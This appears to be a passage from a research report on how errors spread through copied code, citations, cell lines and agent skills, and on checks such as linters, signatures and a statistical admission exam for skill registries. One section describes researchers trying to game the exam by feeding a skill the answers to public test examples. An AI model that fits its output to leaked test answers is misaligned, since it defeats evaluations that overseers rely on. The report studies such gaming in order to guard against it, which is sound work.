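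PointCloudLibrary didn't get the fix until March 3, 2025, when a maintainer accepted *Fix* (tabudz, 2025), a contributor's proposal to apply the same patch. Going by the dates, the delay was about eight and a half years, though He and colleagues describe it as nearly nine. The copy had no entry in a list of dependencies and no version field, so a program that checks such lists couldn't connect it to the security warning. It was also inside a folder that PointCloudLibrary had copied from another library, openNURBS.

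The flaw probably affected fewer people than the long delay suggests. NVD's *CVE-2025-4638 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that PointCloudLibrary has used the computer's own zlib by default since version 1.14.0. The Linux distribution Fedora wasn't affected because it deletes the whole openNURBS folder before building the library, as a maintainer pointed out in the Fedora bug report *CVE-2025-4638 pcl* (Hanwate, 2025).

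Fixing one flaw didn't bring PointCloudLibrary's copy of zlib up to date. Within two months, another contributor proposed *Fix potential vulnerable cloned zlib-functions* (npt-1707, 2025), a patch for a different flaw. The maintainer tried it and found that PointCloudLibrary would no longer build with its copy. The maintainer accepted the proposal five days later, but the build failure shows that a patch written for the current source may not fit an old copy.

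### Whether skills do worse than code

Seddik contrasts the 20.9% for skills with the 47% to 84% for copied code files, but the two studies measured different things.

The code figures cover only security fixes, which almost every project should want and which often come with a public warning, whereas the skill figure covers all kinds of edits. Gao and colleagues read the changes to 256 skills with no known link to the registry. The edits changed the layout in 20% of these skills and updated names or tools in 24%, typically after a change in the surrounding project. For example, one skill was updated with the new name of a configuration file. Anyone who had copied that skill into another project would have been right to ignore the edit.

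The studies also covered very different lengths of time. Seddik's data span the first ten months of the skill format, while half of the dated repairs to copied code took more than 640 days, or about 21 months. If exact fixes took as long as other repairs, only about 24% of the vulnerable files would have received one within 640 days, and fewer within ten months. This rough calculation suggests that much of the gap could come from Seddik's shorter period.

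There is still reason to expect skill corrections to spread poorly, because a wrong command in a skill doesn't normally get the kind of public warning that eventually led someone to PointCloudLibrary. To test this fairly, researchers would need to pick out edits that corrected a definite error, such as a reference to a nonexistent package, and follow the copies for as long as they have followed copied code.

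### When a copy should stay different

Because copies are seldom updated to match their source, new errors reach them slowly, just as corrections do. If the release-notes skill had started with a working command and its author had later replaced it with the invented option, projects that never updated would still have the working command. None of these studies measured how often a later version of a skill was better or worse than the one before.

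Many people also change their copies deliberately. In Wu and colleagues' sample of adapted skills, 11.5% involved a translation, another 11.5% adapted the skill to a different agent or tool, and 9.2% loosened or removed a restriction. Forks of one repository supplied 62% of the sample, so these shares may not hold elsewhere. Overwriting any of these copies with the latest version would undo changes that someone wanted. But the copies usually still need the correction. If a skill contains a wrong command, for example, its Japanese translation needs the right one too.

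Juergens and colleagues asked the developers of five software systems about more than 700 groups of copied code that no longer matched, to find out which differences were deliberate and which were mistakes. The developers confirmed 107 faults, about one for every seven groups. Most of the differences were apparently harmless, but only people who knew the code could identify the harmful ones.

Forks show a similar mix. Zhu and colleagues screened half a million commits that existed only in forks and found 12,284 cases (about 2.5%) in which a change looked useful to another repository in the same family and could be applied there with little adaptation. Their strict criteria would have missed useful changes that needed more work. They checked 153 of the security-related cases by hand, and in 83 the other repository lacked the fix and was potentially still vulnerable.

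## Which practices have slowed copied errors in research and software

Corrections to shared skills often fail to reach the copies, but the skill format is only about a year old. Scientists and programmers have dealt with copied errors for much longer, and researchers have measured how well some of their remedies work. Many of the published figures, however, show only how many people adopted a practice, not whether it reduced errors.

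### Retraction notices

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that the paper is no longer valid, usually because of misconduct or a serious mistake. The notice doesn't change the papers that already cite the retracted one. It can only discourage new citations by authors who find out about it.

To measure how retraction affects citations, Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with about as many others, each picked at random from the same journal and year as a retracted one. The comparison was needed because citations normally rise for a few years after publication and then fall. The retracted papers received an average of 4.85 citations a year before retraction and 1.93 afterward. Over the same period, citations to the other papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73 a year. At that rate of growth, the retracted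 papers would have reached about 5.9, so retraction seems to have cut their citations by about two thirds. It is hard to think of another cause that would have reduced their citations so much without affecting similar papers in the same journals.

Retraction reduced citations more when it came early. Papers retracted within two years of publication then received 30% as many citations as the papers they were compared with, while those retracted later received 48% as many. One would expect this difference if people copy references, because a paper that has been out for years appears in many reference lists, and anyone who copies it from one of them may never see the retraction notice.

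A computer model by LaCroix and colleagues predicts that a late retraction reaches more people, because it assumes that news of a retraction reaches only those who already believe the finding. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested a related prediction, that widely cited papers lose more citations when journals retract them. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with others that had the same number of citations before the retraction. The most cited papers lost the most citations, but they also had more citations to lose. In relative terms, papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost significantly more than papers with one to eight, while the group in between didn't differ significantly from either.

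Some papers are cited more after they are retracted than before. According to Kühberger and colleagues, Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of the MMR vaccine received 642 citations in the 12 years before its retraction and 867 in the 12 years after. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations increased more after retraction for articles that had often been in the news than for those that hadn't. Some of the new citations may be warnings, and others may come from people who missed the retraction notice.

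*Continued use of retracted papers* describes a study that compared equal periods before and after retraction and found that citations fell for 240 of 250 retracted articles. A later review, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, suggests that retraction didn't reduce citations in its field, since about 30% of the cited articles had more citations after retraction than before. But that review had no comparison group, and an article retracted a year after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

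Articles that still cite a paper after its retraction rarely mention the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) quotes a finding by Hsiao and Schneider that only 5.4% of the passages containing such citations in biomedical articles do so.

#### Marking the copy and warning the author

Publishers can also mark the paper itself, so that each new download includes the notice. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* reports that retracted articles without a watermark get more citations than those with one. The watermark may not be the reason, because publishers that add watermarks may also publicize retractions better in other ways. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found no significant difference in citations after retraction between articles with and without a retraction label in the title. However, the typical article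 in both groups received only one such citation, so a label could not have reduced the number by much.

Authors who copy a reference without opening the paper won't see a retraction notice on it, but their reference manager can warn them. Zotero has flagged retracted papers since June 2019, and EndNote since November 2021. EndNote 21 also shows a warning when a user adds a retracted paper to a Word document, according to *Resource Review*. These warnings appear during a task that authors have to do anyway, but their existence doesn't show whether authors heed them.

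In medicine, a retracted paper can still influence conclusions through reviews that used it. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* found 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials in their calculations. The medical bulletin Prescrire points out that 324 of these reviews were published after the retraction, so a check before publication could have prevented the error. The other 523 can only be corrected afterward. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that just 5% of affected reviews were corrected, and that the retracted trials changed the statistical significance of the result in 16% of the 4,095 analyses that included them.

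### Automatic reference checks

Most journal articles now have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's record of the article. A wrong page number is easy to overlook, but a mistyped DOI usually leads nowhere or to a different paper, and software can detect either problem. Checking tools compare a manuscript's references with databases, much as the audits of invented references did for whole archives, and flag those whose details don't match. This should catch misprints as well as invented references.

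Current tools find most bad references but also flag many good ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and sources they couldn't trace.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
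|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Many false alarms came from errors in reading the PDF or from gaps in the databases. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, because most manuscripts have far fewer bad references than these documents. If 10 references in 1,000 were bad, then at the rates in the table RefChecker would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 sound ones, so an editor would look up roughly 50 references for each real problem. Three documents are too few to give reliable rates, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one of them. HalRef was also built for papers in one conference's format, which may partly explain its poor result.

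A final check before publication can catch errors that reviewers miss. Badalova and Mayr note that the organizers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. No one has yet shown that such checks lower the number of invented references authors submit.

The tools compare bibliographic details but don't check whether a source supports the claim. They would have accepted both printed sources for the lichen figure. Errors in identifiers can also spread, as when hundreds of papers cited a real work with the same wrong identifier.

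### Identifiers and DNA tests for cell lines

Errors can also spread through copied cell lines, which are populations of cells that can multiply indefinitely and that laboratories often share. If faster-growing cells get into a culture, they can replace the original cells while the label stays the same. In 1968 Stanley Gartler reported that 19 supposedly independent cell lines were HeLa, a line of cervical cancer cells. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of those 19 lines, HEp-2, still appears in manuscripts as a cancer of the larynx.

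Cell lines are a rare case in which error rates in originals and copies can be compared. Souren and colleagues describe an analysis of 848 leukemia and lymphoma lines that a German cell bank received between 1990 and 2014. The share contaminated with other cells fell from 15% to 6% among lines that came from the laboratory that created them or from a certified bank, but stayed between 14% and 18% among lines that had passed through another laboratory.

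#### Looking up an identifier

A Research Resource Identifier (RRID) is a code for a specific cell line, antibody or other research material. According to *A decade of GigaScience*, the practice of asking authors for these codes began at 25 journals in February 2014. Authors normally find a cell line's code in an online database, which displays a warning if the line is known to be contaminated or mislabeled.

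Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, examined 1,502 cell lines that authors had identified with an RRID (Research Resource Identifier) and found 50 of them (3.3%) on a list of problematic lines. A program also extracted about 305,000 cell-line names from 150,459 other articles, and 8.7% of those names matched the list.

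The true difference is probably smaller. The 8.7% comes from a method that ignores spaces and hyphens in names, and requiring an exact match reduces it to 5.1%. Using cells on the list doesn't always make a study wrong, either. When Babic and colleagues read the papers behind the 50 matches, they found only about 10 needed a closer look. In many of the others, the authors had bought an authentic sample or had described the cells correctly.

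Authors who provide an RRID may also be more careful to begin with. Babic and colleagues found that journals that published RRID papers had a slightly higher share of papers with problematic cell lines than average (17.1% compared with 16.1%), so better journals are unlikely to explain the result. Differences between authors in the same journal still could.

Another problem is that the study counted only RRIDs that authors had supplied themselves. If some authors saw the warning, used the cells anyway and left out the RRID, the rate of bad cells among the reported RRIDs would fall even if nobody had stopped using them. The results are consistent with a real benefit, but they can't establish how large it is.

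The check also fails if an author copies an RRID from another paper and never sees the warning. Babic and colleagues point out this problem but couldn't tell how many authors copy RRIDs this way.

#### Testing the cells

Since 2010, the *International Journal of Cancer* has required authors to show that every human cell line in a manuscript is authentic, preferably with a recent DNA profile. A trained member of the editorial staff checks the documents before the manuscript goes to reviewers.

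Between July 2018 and June 2021, the journal considered 747 manuscripts that used 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% arrived without valid documents. The staff found that 216 lines (5.2%) were mislabeled. Roughly 60% of these are now listed as misidentified in the main public database, so a lookup could have caught them. The other 40% are not listed, so only testing the cells could have exposed them.

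The requirement did less to keep the errors out of the scientific literature as a whole. Souren and colleagues followed 63 manuscripts with severe cell-line problems that the journal had rejected. The journal had told the authors what was wrong, but other journals published 50 of the manuscripts, and 45 of those still included the data from the misidentified cells. In five cases, the authors had renamed the cells.

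The journal also made an exception that let errors through. It accepted a recent invoice in place of a DNA test if the cells came from a supplier that guaranteed their identity. Some cell banks and companies in China were distributing cultures contaminated with HeLa cells, occasionally with misleading test reports. The invoices correctly recorded the source of the cells but didn't reveal the contamination. The journal is now correcting the papers and no longer accepts invoices alone from these suppliers.

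### Gene names that spreadsheets turn into dates

Microsoft Excel can change the gene name SEPT1 to "1-Sep" when someone opens or pastes a list of genes. It gives no warning, and the mistake can be hard to notice among thousands of rows. Researchers who reuse the file then copy the damaged names into their own analyses.

Publicity alone did not reduce gene name errors in research papers. In 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reported these errors in 19.6% of papers with Excel gene lists in 18 journals. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found them in 30.9% of 11,117 papers published from 2014 to 2020. Although the 2016 finding received a lot of attention, the yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, with no lasting fall after that year. The overall rate is higher than in the earlier study partly because the newer software also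 recognized dates that Excel had converted into five-digit numbers.

The committee that names human genes then changed 27 names that Excel treated as dates. MARCH1, for instance, became MARCHF1. The committee consulted the researchers who worked on these genes, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. People who use only the new names don't have to remember special spreadsheet settings to prevent the error.

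The available data show no improvement. In *Gene Updater*, Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022) found date errors in 28 of 81 files (34.6%) that contained gene names and were published with papers in 11 journals in June 2022. Data from Abeysooriya and colleagues give a rate of 21.5% when counted by file instead of by paper. The higher rate doesn't mean the problem got worse. With only 81 files, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 45%, and half of the files came from *Nature Communications*, where errors were already more common than average.

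June 2022 may also have been too early to see the benefit. Koh and colleagues note that most published gene data still had the old names, and anyone who reuses those files in Excel can produce the same errors again. The renaming also left many other names unchanged. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names across 104 groups of organisms that Excel converts to dates. Some conversions depend on the language setting. In Spanish or Italian, for example, a spreadsheet may convert AGO2 to a date in August.

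Renaming genes also creates problems, because the old names remain in the literature. *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* counts about twice as many old or alternative names as official ones in humans, mice and rats. Some old names could refer to more than one current gene, which could confuse readers about up to 18% of human protein-coding genes. The paper recommends permanent identifiers that stay the same when a name changes.

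Changing the spreadsheet software would remove the cause more completely. In Abeysooriya and colleagues' tests, LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not convert the gene names. Excel has let users turn off automatic conversion since 2023, but this helps only people who know about the option.

### Declared dependencies and update proposals

A software project lists the packages it needs and their acceptable versions in a file called a manifest. A lockfile records the exact version of every package installed, including the packages that those packages need, and often a hash of each. Everyone who installs the project from the lockfile gets the same code. Neither mistakes nor corrections in new releases can enter the project until someone updates the lockfile.

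Keeping a good record of dependencies doesn't by itself keep them up to date. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2018), Kula, German and colleagues studied about 4,600 projects on GitHub and found that 81.5% had outdated dependencies. Not all of these versions were faulty, and a team may have good reasons to stay with an old one. But 69% of the developers they interviewed about vulnerable dependencies said they hadn't known about them.

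Update bots use a project's record of its dependencies to alert maintainers to new versions. Dependabot, for example, compares the project's manifest and lockfile with the registry and proposes any update as a pull request, a suggested change that maintainers can test and accept. Maintainers don't have to look for the new version or edit the files themselves, and the proposal appears in the same place as their other work.

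Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* Projects that received automatic pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as those with no such tool. Projects that only displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were current updated 1.4 times as often. Teams that install an update tool probably care more about updates, so the tool may explain only part of the difference. Maintainers accepted only about a third of the pull requests, and some said there were too many notifications.

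Developers accept proposed security fixes more readily. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) found that 2,904 JavaScript projects accepted about 65% of these pull requests, often within a day. Many of the rest became unnecessary because developers had changed the package in another way. The study had no comparison group, but the projects accepted these fixes far faster than developers typically repair copied files with security flaws.

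### Signed packages and origin lines

Since 2023, npm has let publishers attach a signed statement identifying the repository and build process that produced a package. PyPI, the main registry for Python, added a similar feature in 2024. A version number doesn't prove which source code went into a package, but anyone can use the signed statement to check that the package came from the stated source and that nobody has altered it since. This protects mainly against tampering, though it also helps people trace an honest mistake to the code that caused it.

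Both registries leave the choice to the publisher, which affects adoption. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues compared signatures on Maven Central (the main registry for Java), PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Signing was far more common where the registry required it, and good tools improved the quality of the signatures. News of attacks had little influence. The study measured how many packages have valid signatures, and it doesn't show that signed packages contain fewer errors.

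A valid signature confirms who released a piece of code, but the code can still contain a serious mistake. Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, had a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers. The faulty versions had valid signatures from their real developers.

Linux kernel maintainers record provenance more simply, in ordinary text. They support several older versions of the kernel and copy fixes into them from the main version. Their rules require each copied change to include a line such as "commit 1234abcd upstream", which identifies the original change. If the copy differs from the original, the description must explain how.

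When developers correct an error, they can also add a line with "Fixes:" and the identifier of the change that introduced it. Suppose change A contained a mistake, and maintainers copied A into three older versions of the kernel. If a later correction lists A in its "Fixes:" line, a program can search the older versions for copies of A and report that all three need the correction. The copies have their own identifiers, but the program can find them because each also includes A's identifier.

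The kernel's practice addresses the problem of lost copies more directly than any of the others, but there is no similar group of copies without origin lines to compare it with, because the rule covers every change copied into a supported version. Kernel maintainers also have tools and experience that most projects lack. The "Fixes:" line works only if a developer has identified where the error came from.

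### What the more successful practices have in common

A practice may slow copied errors because it adds a check to something people already have to do, keeps a record with each copy, or removes the cause of the error. The table compares the practices on these points.

| Practice | Part of a required step | Record stays with the copy | Removes the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA tests for cell lines | Yes, at one journal | No | No | Caught 216 bad lines, but most rejected papers appeared elsewhere |
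| RRID lookup | At some journals | Yes | No | Fewer problematic lines, but authors may differ |
| Retraction notices | No | Sometimes | No | About two thirds fewer citations |
| Publicity about gene errors | No | No | No | No lasting change |
| New gene names | No | No | Partly | No improvement by June 2022 |
| Update bots | No, but in the usual workflow | Yes | No | 1.6 times as many updates, but teams may differ |
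| Signed packages | On some registries | Yes | No | More signatures, no measured effect on errors |
| Kernel origin lines | Yes | Yes | No | No comparison available |

Adding a check to an existing step has the most support. The cancer journal could refuse bad data when a manuscript was submitted, and update bots notify people of corrections they would otherwise have to look for. Publicity about gene name errors relied on each researcher remembering the problem at the right moment, and the error rate hardly changed.

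Retraction notices are the main exception, because they have a large effect even though nobody has to check for them. This may be partly because retractions are embarrassing and unusual, so people talk about them, whereas a wrong gene name in a supplementary file attracts no attention. Memon and colleagues found that retractions of highly cited papers received more attention online, which fits this explanation. Most corrections to a shared skill would attract little attention, as the wrong gene name does.

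The quality of the check matters too. An editor who has to investigate hundreds of false alarms from a reference checker will probably start ignoring its warnings. Requiring a Research Resource Identifier (RRID) achieves little if authors can satisfy the requirement by copying one.

Records seem to help mainly when something acts on them. Most of the projects that Kula and colleagues studied declared their dependencies but still fell behind on updating them. Bots used the same kind of record to propose specific changes, and projects with bots updated more often. The cancer journal accepted invoices as records of origin, but such a record can be accurate even when the cells are the wrong ones.

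Removing the cause should in principle work best, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Renaming the genes was a poor test of this because the committee could change only the official names, not the old files or Excel's default behavior.

Much of this comparison rests on studies in which people chose whether to adopt the practice. Suppose careful authors use problematic cell lines 3% of the time and others 9%, and only careful authors provide RRIDs. Papers with RRIDs would use problematic lines a third as often even if the lookup had no effect. Making a practice compulsory reduces this bias, but authors can respond by taking their papers elsewhere, as most of those rejected by the cancer journal did. A journal could measure the lookup's effect more clearly by requiring it for a random half of submissions and testing the cells in both halves.

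## What provenance and checking can do for skills

Many of the practices that slowed the spread of copied errors in research and software now have counterparts for skills. Some apply before a registry lists a skill, some while people are copying it, and others after someone finds an error. There is little evidence that they work, because researchers have mostly measured whether a skill helps an agent or contains risky commands, and haven't tested whether a check leaves fewer errors in people's copies.

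### Format checks

A linter is a program that checks a file against fixed rules without running anything in it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied 31 such rules to 138,133 different SKILL.md files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Many of the defects were minor. The most common, in 52.3% of skills, was a description that didn't explain when to use the skill. The next, in 44.3%, was a heading that repeated the skill's name.

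Violations of three rules account for 71.9% of the defects: a skill should describe what it does and when to use it, avoid repeating its name as a heading, and keep long code and numerous examples in separate files. 85.9% of skills break at least one of these rules, so a registry that enforced all three would reject most skills.

Descriptions are worth checking because agents use them to choose skills. Zhang and colleagues ran keyword searches over the descriptions of 20,000 skills, with search terms from each skill's repository. The right skill came first in 88.5% of searches if its description followed the rules and in 82.6% if it didn't. Agents choose with a language model instead of a keyword search, so the difference may be smaller for them.

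None of the 31 rules tests whether an instruction is true, and the invented command `npx react-codeshift` breaks none of them. Automatic repair can miss such errors too. When GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, was given 200 defective skills with lists of their defects, it fixed 58.4% of the defects and rarely introduced new ones. But fixing headings and descriptions doesn't require checking whether a command is real, so a repaired skill could be tidier and still contain the same error.

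Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, compared skills' format scores with their measured benefit at NVIDIA. The format scores came from a linter that applies about 50 rules in milliseconds. For 62 skills also tested with live agents, the correlation between format score and benefit was −0.02. Scores from a language model that had read the skills did no better, with a correlation of −0.03. The sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship, but neither score is a substitute for running the skill.

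### Looking up what a skill names

An existence check looks up the packages, files and command options that a skill mentions. Before Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, a lookup on npm would have shown that the package did not exist.

Who can do the check depends on what the skill names. The invented release-notes skill from the start of this report has one example of each kind:

| Reference in the skill | Where to look it up | Who can do it |
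|---|---|---|
| `scripts/check_links.py` | The skill's own folder | The author or a registry, before listing |
| `git log --since-last-tag` | Git's documentation, or a trial run | The author or a registry, before listing |
| `docs/CHANGES.md` | The project that uses the skill | Only the adopter, and again whenever the project changes |

Checking each skill's own folder could have caught the references to missing files in the wshobson/agents catalog. NVIDIA's linter has a rule about the presence of script files, but Kevin and colleagues list no rule for package names or for paths in a user's project. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured how many public skills would fail such checks.

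Lookups also raise false alarms, because a skill may name a file that the agent is supposed to create or use a made-up package name as an example. Treude and Baltes also got false alarms when they looked for stale names in instruction files.

A name can also exist and still be wrong, as `react-codeshift` has been since January. Some errors contain no name that a program could look up. For an outdated convention such as "Use print()", a better defense is to tell the agent to follow existing code when documents contradict it.

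### Tests with and without the skill

Since even popular skills may not help, NVIDIA now runs agents with and without a skill before publishing it. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, a skill that doesn't improve an agent's performance isn't ready for release, whatever its security results.

Kevin and colleagues report 947 pairs of runs with 58 skills in four agent programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.21 higher with the skill. The score rose in 72.8% of the pairs and fell in 87 (9%). Some of the gain is built into the scoring, since one of its six parts gives credit for opening the skill, which an agent without the skill can't do. The part that measures only whether the agent achieved the user's goal rose from 0.47 to 0.69, which is more convincing evidence.

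The runs in which the score fell had problems that a linter can't detect. In some, the agent found the skill but then gave a truncated answer or skipped a check. Others failed for unrelated reasons, so someone has to read the record before blaming the skill.

Tests drafted from a skill can repeat its mistakes. Kevin and colleagues encourage authors to write their own test tasks, but their software can also have a model draft tasks and expected behavior from SKILL.md. A test drafted this way from react-modernization might list running `react-codeshift` as the expected behavior and penalize an agent that used the right tool. To catch errors in the skill, the expected results have to come from a source other than the skill, such as working code or the tool's documentation.

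The same research gives a reason not to install whole catalogs. In a separate test, the average benefit stayed about the same as the number of skills available to the agent rose from one to 20. With 50 skills, the pass rate fell to 55%, and the average run took about 21 minutes, compared with about four minutes with one skill.

### An admission exam for registries

A registry that admits skills on the basis of such tests faces three statistical problems. It tests many skills, so a few useless ones will pass by luck. If it stops a test early when the answer looks clear, lucky results are more likely to count. Authors can also revise and resubmit rejected skills, and even an honest author who does this repeatedly will eventually get a useless skill accepted. Chettupalli and Dingari designed an exam that deals with all three problems.

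#### Hidden tasks

The exam needs a program that generates many variants of a task and a way to check the answers automatically. The registry first records a hash of the skill, so the author can't change it unnoticed. The examiner then fixes the rules of the exam and a secret number, and publishes a hash of both. Later, a public source of random numbers issues a value that nobody could have predicted, and the program combines it with the secret number to generate the variants. This prevents the author from fitting the skill to the tasks and the examiner from picking tasks that suit the skill.

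The researchers tried to beat the exam by giving one skill the answers to 300 public examples. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent passed 12 of 191 hidden variants with the skill and 12 without it, and the skill failed the exam.

#### The betting test

The agent attempts each variant with and without the skill. The result, D, is 1 if it passes only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the outcome is the same. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets a fraction s of the current fund on the skill each time. After n variants the fund is

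(1 + s × D₁) × (1 + s × D₂) × … × (1 + s × Dₙ)

With s = 0.25, for example, a win multiplies the fund by 1.25 and a loss multiplies it by 0.75. If the skill is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the fund doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A registry that accepts a 5% risk of error can admit the skill as soon as the fund reaches $20, which takes 14 wins at this stake if there are no losses. The version that Chettupalli and Dingari recommend divides the money among many different stakes, because nobody knows beforehand which one suits the skill.

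The 5% limit covers the whole exam, so the examiner can look at the fund after every variant. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this. In simulations, repeating one after each variant admitted 20% to 34.5% of useless skills.

A second bet, that the skill raises the pass rate by less than five percentage points, ends the exam early when the skill clearly isn't helping much. Otherwise the exam stops after a maximum number of variants, usually 600.

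#### Errors across skills and attempts

The limit for passing the exam becomes stricter as the number of exams grows and loosens somewhat each time a skill is admitted. This is meant to keep useless skills that pass by luck to no more than 5% of admitted skills, on average.

All attempts at the same skill share a single 5% allowance, however many times the author tries. The limit is 2.2% for the first attempt, 0.7% for the second and 0.4% for the third. In the bet, the fund has to reach about $46 on the first attempt and $139 on the second. The stricter of the registry's limit and the skill's limit applies.

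In simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed 42.4% of the time when each exam was treated separately. Sharing the allowance across attempts reduced this to 2.4%. The correction works only if the registry recognizes versions of the same skill, so an author can get around it by opening a new account.

#### How many tasks it takes

Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that certifying the median helpful skill in a single exam takes 56 variants, or 135 with a correction for testing a library of 87 skills. The 95% intervals are wide (31 to 75 and 62 to 178). SkillsBench has only 18 comparisons per skill.

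The estimates come from resampling those 18 comparisons as if each used a different variant of a task, but all 18 used the same task with different combinations of model and agent software. The estimates are also optimistic because they cover only skills that had seemed to help. They are useful for planning, but an actual exam could take much longer.

A registry can't save money by reusing old results from runs without the skill, because if the model has improved since those runs, the improvement can look like a benefit of the skill. In a simulation of this situation, every statistical test, including the betting test, admitted a useless skill at least 65% of the time.

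#### The placebo that passed

Chettupalli and Dingari ran the exam with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The exam admitted the two helpful skills they had written and three published by other people. It rejected skills that gave wrong rules for reading access logs and order records. Haiku passed 1 of the order task's 26 variants when given the wrong rules, compared with 10 without them.

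It also admitted a placebo, a text of similar length to the real skill that contained none of the rules the test graded. The task was to write in Associated Press style, and the placebo gave general advice on news writing and fact-checking. Haiku passed 9 of 44 variants with the placebo and 1 without it, and Nemotron passed 8 of 68 with it and none without. The researchers think the advice reminded the models of conventions they already knew. They don't count this as a false admission, since the text did raise the pass rate.

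In a math test, a skill with deliberately wrong shortcuts raised Nemotron's pass rate by 5.7 points across 600 variants. Without the skill, the model calculated at such length that it ran out of space in 35% of its answers, compared with 1% when it had the skill. The evidence wasn't strong enough to admit the skill, but the researchers estimate that with 2,000 variants it would have passed 81% of the time, if the measured benefit was real.

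The exam therefore measures whether a text helps, and a text can help even if some of it is false. If react-modernization had improved agents' work overall, it could have passed despite its invented command. An existence check would have caught the command but couldn't have shown whether the skill was worth using, so a registry needs both the exam and the existence check.

### Signatures and trust labels

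A signature on a skill, like one on a software package, provides provenance but doesn't verify the content. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

NVIDIA signs a skill after testing and review. The signature covers every file in the skill's folder, including scripts and reference documents, and is stored there as a separate file. To check it, a user downloads NVIDIA's certificate and runs a verification program. Strict verification fails if someone has added a file since the signing. An earlier NVIDIA post gave example commands with an option that ignores added files, but the current documentation recommends strict verification for production use.

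Because the signature is in the folder, it stays with a complete copy even if the copy passes through several catalogs, which would help people trace it. But any change invalidates the signature, so verification fails in the same way whether a team has corrected a wrong file path or someone has damaged the team's copy.

Some publishers combine several checks into a single label. NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" if it has met five conditions, which support different conclusions:

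| Condition | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|
| Listed from the team that owns the product | Who is responsible for the skill |
| Signed | This is the version that NVIDIA released |
| Scanned | The scanner found no unresolved serious risk |
| Tested with and without the skill | How the skill affected an agent on the test tasks |
| Documented in a skill card | What the owner says about its purpose, license and limits |

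Only testing gives evidence about whether a skill's instructions work, and only for the tasks and models tested. Automated scanners miss some problems, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

The meaning of a label can also change. In its earlier post, NVIDIA already called its skills "verified" but described quality testing as the next step, so the label gave users less evidence then than it does now. A registry could avoid this confusion by showing each check with its date and version instead of one overall label.

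### Reviewing the sources that people copy from

Checks at a registry can't reach skills that people copy directly between repositories. Reviewers could instead check the repositories that supply most of the copies. Seddik tested ways to choose those repositories.

Seddik used a statistical model to rank repositories by how likely people were to copy from them. The model was trained on copying before April 1, 2026, and used each repository's number of skills, how often people had already copied from it, its stars and its age. Seddik then used data from after that date, which the model hadn't seen, to simulate reviewers removing every high-risk skill from the 100 top-ranked repositories. The simulation assumed that removing a skill also prevented any later copies descended from it.

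This would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for a review of the 100 repositories with the most stars. The model's ranking also beat the star ranking when Seddik moved the dividing date a month earlier or later. Even a ranking made with full knowledge of later adoptions would have prevented only about a quarter of the high-risk ones, because roughly half involved skills that didn't exist yet at the time of the review. Reviewers would therefore have to keep rechecking the same repositories. They would usually have some time, since a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week.

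A "high-risk" skill in this study is one that includes executable programs, approves the use of tools in advance or tells the agent to do something risky. The flags mark what a skill can do, not whether it is malicious or wrong. A well-made skill that deletes temporary files could be flagged, and one with the wrong test command might not be. So the 14.9% isn't an estimate of how many errors a review would stop. The ranking should also help reviewers find errors, because errors spread through the same copying, but reviewers would still have to recognize them.

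The figure may also be too high. The simulation doesn't seem to allow for the possibility that developers who no longer found a skill in one catalog might copy it from another. Both the ranking and the test rely on Seddik's reconstruction of who copied from whom, which often didn't match the installers' records of the source.

### Finding the copies of a known error

Once someone finds an error, a text search is the simplest way to locate the copies. Eriksen used one to find 237 repositories with the false command. A text search misses copies that people have reworded or moved. Zhu and colleagues tried to find such copies with SkillReuse, their program for detecting similar skills.

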